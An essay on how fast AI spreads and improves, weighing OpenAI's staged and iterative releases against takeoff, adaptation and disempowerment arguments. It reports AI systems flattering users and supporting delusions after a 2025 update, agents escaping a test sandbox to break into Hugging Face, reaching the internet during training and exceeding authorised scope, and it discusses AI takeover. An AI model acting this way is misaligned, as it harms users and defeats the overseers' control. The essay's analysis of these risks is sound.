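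Calculators were also still changing when schools and examiners accepted them. They were accepted by the mid-1990s, about a decade before Texas Instruments introduced the graphing calculator that it then left unchanged. But with each new calculator, students still had to frame the problem. Chatbots have taken over more and more of the work, and they are now built into search engines, where a pupil can use one without meaning to. Everill likewise expects schools to find AI harder to accommodate than calculators, because it keeps developing while companies push it into homework.

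For schools, the constant change in chatbots seems to be a bigger problem than their rapid spread, and one they can do more about. Schools cannot undo that spread, but they can refuse to buy products that change without their consent, as Los Angeles has threatened to do. New York's approved products, which have narrow tasks and weekly time limits, are a step towards something like the classroom calculator. The speed of the spread may matter more for students already in school, since many of them will leave before their schools have worked out what to do.

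New York plans to study the moratorium and the high school pilots during the year, and a coalition of educators, parents and others will publish recommendations. Because the moratorium applies to nearly every pupil below the ninth grade, the city will have no similar group of its own pupils using AI in class to compare them with. Many of the children will also keep using chatbots at home, so even a good comparison would measure the effect of removing AI from lessons, which may be much smaller than the effect of removing it from all schoolwork.

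## OpenAI's policy of releasing AI in steps

OpenAI regards a steady series of releases as a safety measure, although schools have struggled with chatbots that keep changing. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases increasingly powerful systems so that the company and the public can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI is deliberately trying to make the introduction of AI gradual, whereas nobody planned the gradual spread of calculators and computers, which depended on prices, habits and institutions.

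### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped to gain time for a discussion.

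That May, OpenAI turned the delay into a procedure it called staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions, leaving time after each one for people to study the model and look for misuse. Meanwhile it shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from three of the versions:

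| Release | Parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | not reported |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added little credibility, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Another partner showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

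*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's 2019 report on the staged release, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits. OpenAI could use this time well because it had already built the strongest version and knew what each stage was leading to. In August, OpenAI said it might still change its plan for the final version because of a partner's findings or malicious use of the version it had just published.

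The delay gave less protection than the schedule suggests, because a company can hold back a capability only until somebody else has it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the delay. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI completed its schedule mainly to give later developers an example to follow.

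### The reasoning behind the policy

In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 through an online interface, which let developers use the model without having a copy. The company could then see how people used GPT-3 and stop those who abused it. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), it had prepared mainly for political disinformation. It caught hundreds of people and groups attempting misuse, but many wanted to do other things, such as advertise dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's output, because people running earlier influence campaigns had written long texts by hand. A trial showed that these limits had little effect on violations of its rules.

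GPT-3 is good evidence for the policy. OpenAI had studied misuse since 2018 but still prepared for the wrong kinds, and it corrected its mistakes while the harms were fairly small.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI applied the same approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation "while the stakes are relatively low". It wanted to minimise situations in which society has only one chance to get something right. It added that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

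Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the main assumption, that AI progress is continuous. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, developers can learn from the current system how to make the next one safe.

This works only if the next system resembles the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over, people have time to act on those lessons, and they can repair their mistakes along the way. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little.

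OpenAI itself gave a reason for doubt in 2023, when it said that AI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly. It expected the final stages of the transition to be fast even if the early ones were slow. If so, the lessons would be least likely to apply when the stakes were highest.

### Nate Soares's comments on the draft

Before publishing the 2023 post, Altman showed a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI. Soares did not think releasing weak systems would help with problems that people must solve on the first attempt. He expected a sharp change in what AI can do, whether or not companies had released earlier systems. The policy also struck him as a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.

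Soares agreed that developers should learn from the systems they have, but pointed out that they can do so by examining how a model works internally. He wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped, researchers would have many years of such work to catch up on.

Soares also objected to the promise in Altman's draft that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. He found this too vague and asked for more detail. The published version adds only that the plans are those "around continuous deployment", and it gives no measure of when the balance would have shifted.

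Steady progress so far cannot settle the main disagreement, because Soares predicted a jump that would come later. His alternative would also miss some of what researchers can learn from releasing a model. By looking inside GPT-3, they might have learned that it could write misleading advertisements, but they could hardly have learned that so many people would want to use it to advertise dubious medicines.

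### Miles Brundage and the history of GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed the GPT-2 decision to its old belief in a sudden leap, which it said had led it to treat the model with "outsized caution". In another version of the passage, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company called its caution "disproportionate".

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, helped write the 2019 announcement and accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He also said that none of OpenAI's caution depended on expecting a sudden leap.

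The documents from 2019 support him. In them, OpenAI justified its caution by citing the risks of deception, abuse and spam, which are the same whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. Altman has since accepted part of this. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but says that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

Brundage was more concerned about the future. He thought OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless people who raised concerns had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous attitude to advanced AI. A company that releases its systems in steps still needs a rule for what to do when nobody knows whether the next step is safe. In 2019 OpenAI waited, and little misuse followed. This doesn't show that waiting was a mistake, because nobody could have known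 in advance how much misuse there would be.

OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that the new account also suited OpenAI's business, since a company that sells access to AI benefits if releasing it counts as safety work.

### The flattering update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company rolled out an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognised a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

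OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For this update it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers, and made other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

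The update did well on standard tests before the launch, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it before launch. It launched the update because of the favourable user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

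So release did expose a fault that the tests had missed, but OpenAI could have found much of it earlier by listening to its testers. Wide use also showed, as a laboratory test could not have, that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. This made flattery more dangerous than the company had assumed.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block future launches, even when the measurements looked good. It also said it would test for flattery, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users took part in a trial without knowing it.

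OpenAI learned this lesson only after the update had harmed users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's explanation does not estimate how many people the update hurt, so the extent of the harm is hard to judge. The company could also correct this fault within days because anyone could recognise the flattery in a single conversation. If a model slowly made its users more dependent on it, a weekend of monitoring would probably show only that they liked it.

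### Harm before release in 2026

In April 2026, Altman described iterative deployment as a way to give society time to understand and absorb each new level of AI capability. He added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods when the company would have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious problems before going further.

In July a group of OpenAI's models, not all of them public, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had run the test without the usual safeguards because it expected the environment to contain the models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that by late October OpenAI had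 told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents.

Iterative deployment is meant to expose society to a system's risks gradually, after each release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing, so a more gradual release would not have prevented it. Hugging Face's staff may have learned something from weaker public models, but the public had no experience of this combination of models running without safeguards.

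OpenAI also tried a new model, designed to work for long periods, on some of its own employees. The model took unwanted actions of kinds that OpenAI's tests had not covered. The company suspended access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The trial is good evidence that developers learn from use, and trying a model on a small, closely watched group is much safer than giving it to everyone. But the public learned only what OpenAI decided to publish about the trial.

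OpenAI then slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to do more safety testing. The model had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 3 September a limited set of organisations got access, and paying users were to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

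This resembles the staged release of GPT-2, except that access expands by user and function instead of by model size. But GPT-2's stages lasted about three months each, and a few days are hardly enough for outsiders to study a much more powerful model. The restriction on cyber functions does more to reduce the danger, although it also keeps most people from learning by using them.

In response to the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

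The improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version. Late in September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That same month, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, resumed on 1 October, and later said it would keep them off the internet during training. These events clearly illustrated the warning in OpenAI's 2025 statement that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive".

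The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also counts in OpenAI's favour. After the flattering update, OpenAI promised to block launches over bad behaviour, and this time it blocked the model before the public got it. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Subscribers on several plans and outside developers could use it from the first day, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*.

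The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages for a model: research, use by employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow down releases. The staged process is a sensible response to the July incident, because the steps now begin before a model leaves the company.

### Does frequent release speed up the race?

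Every release shows competitors what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. If this makes advanced AI arrive sooner, society loses some of the time to adapt that iterative deployment was supposed to provide.

Suppose companies working in secret would take ten years to build advanced AI and show the public their systems only in the last year. If they released products throughout, competition might cut the ten years to six. The public would then have six years of experience with AI instead of one, but safety researchers would have four fewer years to make advanced AI safe. These figures are invented, but they show how the policy could help with harms that people learn to handle through use and worsen risks that take long research to address.

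OpenAI's 2018 Charter expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In 2022 OpenAI argued that safety and commercial success often go together, since customers strongly preferred models trained to follow their intentions, which it had developed for safety research. It conceded that this would not always be true, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate. In the 2023 post it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" as a possible drawback of deployment that could make it change its plans.

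By late 2026 OpenAI was asking for outside help. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four. On 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company published an essay calling for shared standards. Companies would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the standards are also meant to keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

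This would reverse the burden of proof that worried Brundage, since the developer would have to show that going ahead was safe. Proposing it also means accepting much of the objection about competition, because if a company loses ground whenever it pauses, it cannot guarantee enough time between releases on its own. OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic was due to go public, and claimed that the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

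It is much harder to say how far releases have accelerated the race, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without ChatGPT. Withholding a model also does not necessarily stop competitors. OpenAI publicly described what GPT-2 could do but held back the full version, and researchers copied it before OpenAI released it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, has suggested a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. His rule would give the public about as long with each model as one of GPT-2's stages lasted, and would stop companies from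 building a series of increasingly capable systems in secret.

But Patel's rule would give a company a new reason to release a model it has doubts about, if it wanted to use that model in its own research. Under the rule, OpenAI could not have used GPT-6.1 Astra to develop a successor without first releasing it to the public, even though the company considered it unfit. Legislators would also have to decide whether a model like GPT-6 Astra counts as public while only trusted testers can use its most dangerous functions.

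## Whether gradual spread lowers or raises the risk from advanced AI

Spacing out releases does not slow the improvement of a company's unreleased systems, so the public could have years of practice with AI and still face something unfamiliar. Whether gradual spread makes advanced AI safer therefore depends on both how fast the best systems improve and how fast people adopt them, which people often confuse.

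### Four combinations of speed

| | Use spreads slowly | Use spreads fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability improves slowly** | Electric motors in factories | Pocket calculators in American homes |
| **Capability improves fast** | The strongest AI stays with a few organisations while the public uses weaker versions | Everyone gets the strongest AI at about the same time |

When a technology improves slowly, what people learn about using it stays useful. A factory layout designed for electric motors worked for years, and so did a good lesson plan for calculators, even though pupils adopted the devices quickly.

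Chatbots have both improved and spread quickly. Schools had little warning, but millions of people, including the industry's critics, could find out for themselves what current systems do.

If AI capabilities advanced quickly but spread slowly, adoption surveys would look reassuring. Few firms would be using the strongest systems, and voters and legislators would be learning about AI from weaker ones. Meanwhile, a few developers, and perhaps governments, could use the strongest systems for research, hacking or political influence, and hardly anyone outside those groups would have the experience to judge what they were doing.

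How far behind the public falls depends on both speeds. If people get each system after a fixed lag, and some measure of capability doubles at a steady rate, then:

strongest system / public system = 2^(lag / doubling time)

If AI capability on some measure doubles every year and the public gets each system six months after it is built, the strongest system is about 1.4 times as capable on that measure as anything the public has. If capability doubles every month, the same lag makes it 64 times as capable. A six-month lag hardly matters now, but it could matter a great deal once AI speeds up AI research and shortens the doubling time.

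In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan put the current lag at a few months at most, because leading companies sell access to their systems and openly published models soon catch up. Their earlier essay for the institute argues that the speed of technical progress is not directly relevant, since both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI. That is reasonable for harms that need many users, but AI can also cause harm before it is deployed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so no adoption survey would have counted them.

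### Davidson's model of a continuous takeoff

AI could improve continuously, without sudden jumps, and still improve so fast that there is little time to adjust. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast it might improve in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in January 2023.

Davidson's model starts from the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in software. It estimates how much more of this computing power developers need for AI that can do every job than for AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value. His estimates range from 10 times as much to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000. Two feedback loops help developers reach the higher level. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI takes over part of the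 research that improves AI.

AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress enormously. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers now double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Human researchers will have used up the easy improvements by the time AI matches them, so suppose that a doubling then takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its developer could run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the training hardware. If each copy does the work of one researcher, the next doubling takes 4 million / 100 million = 0.04 years, or about two weeks. The published example gives a more cautious figure of about a month.

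It would take longer if the copies got in each other's way or had to wait for experiments and new chips. Davidson represents such bottlenecks with the kind of formula that Demirer and colleagues applied to software development. In a simplified form:

output = ((1 - w) × A^ρ + w × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A and H are again the work of AI and of people, and w is the weight of the human part. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily AI's work can replace people's, and a more negative ρ means a tighter bottleneck. If H stays at 1 and A grows without limit, output cannot exceed w^(1/ρ). Davidson uses a ρ of -0.5. The estimate for software development corresponds to -3, which gives very different limits:

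| Weight of human work (w) | Highest output if ρ = -0.5 | Highest output if ρ = -3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 100 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.01 | 10,000 times | 4.6 times |

If AI research is as hard to speed up as releasing software has been, an explosion would be prevented even if people still had to do only a small share of the work. But the estimate of -3 comes from programmers using today's tools, and the limit disappears if people no longer have to do any of the work.

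In Davidson's central scenario, AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them in about three years, and is well beyond human ability within another year. This change involves no sudden jump, but it could still be too fast for the courts to keep up, since American states waited about three years for their case against Meta to come to trial.

Davidson's model measures what AI could do if firms adapted it to each job, so it is compatible with slow spread. Most offices might still be using AI for a few hours a week when it becomes able to replace everyone who works there.

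The three-year figure is a guess that depends on many other guesses. The model has 16 main settings and 50 others, and Davidson ran it repeatedly with values drawn from a plausible range for each. It still predicts an acceleration after most changes to a single setting, but not if bottlenecks dominate, if adding researchers hardly helps, or under its own "conservative" settings. Some of its dates also look wrong now, since Davidson expected investors to become seriously excited about AI only around 2034. Researchers at Nate Soares's institute, MIRI, think somebody may discover a much better method, after which AI could improve more suddenly than the model predicts and trends in computing power would be a poor guide.

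### What people can do with the extra time

The simplest argument for gradual spread is that AI will make its first serious mistakes while it is weak or few people depend on it, and that these mistakes will prompt action. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. It led to new curbs, such as circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices move too far.

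Early harm gives people a reason to act, but they may not act in time. A market crash is a favourable case because everybody sees it at once and somebody has the authority to respond. The Therac-25's overdoses were harder to recognise because each hospital knew only about its own. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

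Bernardi and colleagues want society to prepare deliberately. They distinguish adaptation from attempts to control which AI systems exist and who can use them. Adaptation means reducing the harm that a given capability does once it has spread, and it can happen at three points. Take a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away their passwords:

- The company can help to avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find.
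- It can defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them see the most sensitive files.
- It can prepare a remedy, for instance by keeping some false documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what he has stolen.

To help society adapt to advanced AI, governments and companies have to forecast a risk, choose a response, carry it out, measure whether it works, and start again. Bernardi and colleagues argue that this adaptation will be necessary because controlling access to AI gets harder as costs fall. The computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

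The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, starts from the same falling costs. She contrasts the frontier, which keeps getting more expensive to reach, with any fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack the power grid. Reaching a fixed level may at first take a world-class computing cluster, but often only a couple of years later a high-end gaming chip will do. Keeping it from terrorists indefinitely would mean watching ever more people, as if each year a nuclear bomb needed less uranium. She recommends using the interval before the ability becomes common, which she calls an adaptation buffer:

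buffer = date of wide availability - date when the capability is clearly foreseeable

Suppose tests give six months' warning before a developer's model gains a dangerous hacking ability, and anyone can get that ability 18 months after the developer does. Defenders then have a buffer of two years to prepare. If hospitals need three years to replace their vulnerable systems, they will be exposed for one year, unless better forecasts start the buffer earlier or the developer extends it by delaying the model's publication. Toner supports both measures, and also wants defenders to use the strongest models before others can. Toner thought that one real buffer had already begun, for AI that can help novices make known pathogens.

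Toner's proposal depends on the strongest systems spreading gradually, with defenders getting them early and attackers late. If everyone gets them at the same slow rate, defenders have more time but no head start on attackers.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic about defenders. Automated tools have been better than unaided people at finding security flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems. For biological attacks, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They also warn against restrictions, noting that the American government once tried to control encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

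They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI during the transition. The internet had a similar short period in its early years, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Extra time may also go unused, because resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, requires many agencies and organisations to act together, which the American government does badly. A president can more easily restrict a few AI companies.

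The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts at resilience as "uneven and largely untested". It is also unclear what these efforts should achieve. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) identifies a tension between coping, which preserves a system as it is, and adapting, which may require changing it. For example, a school could cope with chatbots by going back to handwritten exams, while adapting might require it to reconsider what its pupils should learn.

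### Which lessons carry over to stronger systems

Some lessons from early AI should hold for later AI. Once a hospital repairs a flaw in its network, no attacker can use that flaw, however good their software is. Stockpiles of protective equipment and backup power also remain useful regardless of how the next model behaves.

Lessons about the AI systems are less reliable. Weak AI may behave well because people can check its work, and that protection disappears when they no longer can. Similarly, the Therac-25 lacked the hardware that had kept its predecessor safe. Bernardi and colleagues propose audits and human approval for important decisions, but they expect more capable AI to be harder to supervise, so that auditors come to rely on AI too. If so, the formal rules for oversight could become stricter while people understood less of what they were approving.

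Toner limits her own argument because people have long experience of criminals using new tools, but none of machines more capable than themselves. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover, and is also pessimistic about our chances if several dangers arrive within a few years. The best argument for gradual spread therefore concerns misuse by people, and it doesn't extend easily to the loss of control that many warnings are about.

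### How small steps can add up

Gradual change can also create danger. People usually examine a new technology when a change is large enough to attract attention. Suppose a regulator investigates any change that adds at least 1 per cent to the chance of a disaster, and companies make twenty changes that add 0.9 per cent each. The regulator would investigate none of them, even though the combined chance is 1 - 0.991^20, or about 17 per cent, and a single change of that size would have led to an investigation.

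*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) develops an accumulative view of the risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a further shock, which a healthy society would have survived, causes a collapse. It contrasts this with the decisive view, in which AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects in one abrupt event. The paper draws on systems analysis, the study of how trouble spreads between connected parts. For example, when one power station fails, its neighbours can be forced to carry more than they can handle, and the whole grid goes down.

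Her example is an imagined world in 2040 where fake evidence has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has become normal in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government will struggle to organise retraining if nobody believes it, and unemployed people have more reason to distrust it.

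The scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but not how likely it is. A long series of small harms also gives people many chances to notice and respond. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, but assumes the general trend is towards greater fragility. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that she considers only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist.

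People can also get used to a hazard, as the operator at Tyler got used to restarting the Therac-25. An office that finds a harmless mistake in its chatbot's work every day may stop worrying about mistakes just when the chatbot starts doing more important tasks. Slow change gives this habit more time to form. But people sometimes become less tolerant of a hazard over time, as the British did with smoking and road deaths. This is more likely when somebody counts the injuries, because people then don't have to rely on their own sense of what is normal.

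The third danger, described in Collingridge's dilemma, is that people come to depend on a technology before they know what is wrong with it. Jedlička gives the example of American railways, which used more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. It took the war and the Union's victory to make one of them the standard. He expects early choices about AI, such as which data to train on and whether to publish models openly, to have similarly lasting effects on later systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that dependence can begin before the technology works. If students and employers expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in that skill, soon leaving fewer people to fall back on.

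Fast adoption also creates dependence, and it leaves less time to choose a good standard first. Reversal becomes harder as people give up more of the old way of working, so an organisation can protect itself, however quickly it adopts AI, by keeping some staff who can still do the work without it.

Slow spread also gives more people time to get hold of a dangerous capability. Every year a model exists, training a copy gets cheaper and more people learn how to remove its safeguards. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. But defenders can use the same years to prepare. More time therefore helps if defenders use it better than attackers do, and small hospitals and schools are poorly equipped to do that without help.

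### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that would remain even if nobody misused AI and no AI system tried to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present because they need people. They think explicit influence, such as voting or boycotting a company, matters less than the implicit influence people have because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

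In the United States, labour has received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, most of that labour income would stop going to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. Earlier tools, such as the calculator, did not threaten workers' income in this way because people still had to direct them.

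Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare them with states that live on oil revenue, which rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. A government that taxed AI companies and had automated its police and army would be in a similar position. Citizens could still vote, but officials would lose little by ignoring them. Culture could also come to depend less on people if AI systems produced and selected most of what they read and watch. Until now, a harmful ideology could last only if enough people survived to spread it, but AI systems could spread one without them.

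The process can happen without anyone planning it, because each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind a rival. Early results may also be good. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete, so someone who judged by wages would see nothing wrong until late in the process.

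The usual remedies can shift the problem from the economy or culture to the government. If the government supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over them when it needs them less. If it protects culture from harmful AI, it also decides what people may see.

Jedlička accepts that the paper covers more of society than older accounts of AI risk, but thinks it treats people as passive. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. He expects skilled professionals to organise more effectively than earlier victims of automation, and the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, so he thinks disempowerment is unlikely to be worldwide and uniform. He also thinks that fear of very advanced AI could cause serious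 social conflict before such AI exists. Such conflict could slow AI down but would itself be dangerous.

His historical examples are less encouraging than he suggests. He concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers, and London's newspaper printers lost their strike because Rupert Murdoch already had another workforce. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which nearly everyone is as replaceable as those printers were. They add that AI could help a government predict and suppress a revolt.

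If Kulveit and colleagues are right, gradual change helps only people who bargain while they are still needed. The researchers propose tracking the loss of influence directly, for instance by measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

"Gradual Disempowerment" shows how a gradual transition could end badly if AI can replace people in almost every role, so a slow transition alone does not guarantee safety. The paper does not claim that a sudden transition would be better, and it leaves open whether a slow one lowers the risk.

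### Can delay make a later jump larger?

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* is an attempt by two people outside OpenAI to explain why developers should not slow down to gain extra time. They attribute the argument to Altman and do not fully accept it.

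The argument depends on what researchers call an overhang, meaning resources that developers could use but have not. Suppose a rule holds training runs at their present size for three years while the available computing power doubles every year. When the rule ends, a developer can go straight to training a model with eight times as much computing power. Without the rule, the public and safety researchers would first have seen models trained with two and four times as much.

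According to the post, time during the takeoff is also more valuable than time before it, because safety researchers can then study powerful systems instead of imagining them, and legislators can respond to something that exists. The post also argues that developers can coordinate more easily now, while there are few of them. Withholding finished products can create a jump too, because a competitor may release something similar later, and the public then sees several years of progress at once.

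A reader who commented on the post estimated how much time a pause would gain and lose. If better chips and better software contribute equally to progress, and a pause stops only the software research, then developers quickly recover half the lost ground afterwards. A six-month pause would add six months at today's level and remove three months later, when AI is more capable. That is worthwhile unless a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another commenter thought it was worth ten times as much for alignment research, in which case the pause gains six months and loses the equivalent of thirty. Both numbers are guesses. To settle the question, the two sides would have to estimate how much of the lost ground developers would recover and how much more a month during the takeoff is worth.

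In principle, a government that wanted to slow AI could also avoid the overhang by limiting the production of advanced chips as well as their use. One commenter argued that this would be easier than controlling software, because chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. Another objected that companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, hurrying now would shorten the time before the takeoff without slowing the takeoff itself.

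The claim about coordination is weaker now, because the post relies on the leading laboratories all being Western, and Kapoor and Narayanan now think that rival states can match the best systems within months. So the argument supports designing a pause carefully and taking many small steps rather than one large one. It gives little support for going as fast as possible, which would also leave people too little time to learn from each step.

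### Rules that take three years to revise

Suppose a government needs three years to revise its rules on AI, and the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months, which is close to several recent estimates. Task length would double nine times in those three years, a 512-fold increase. If legislators start work when AI can do one-hour tasks, then by the time their rules take effect it can do tasks of 512 hours, or nearly 13 weeks of full-time work.

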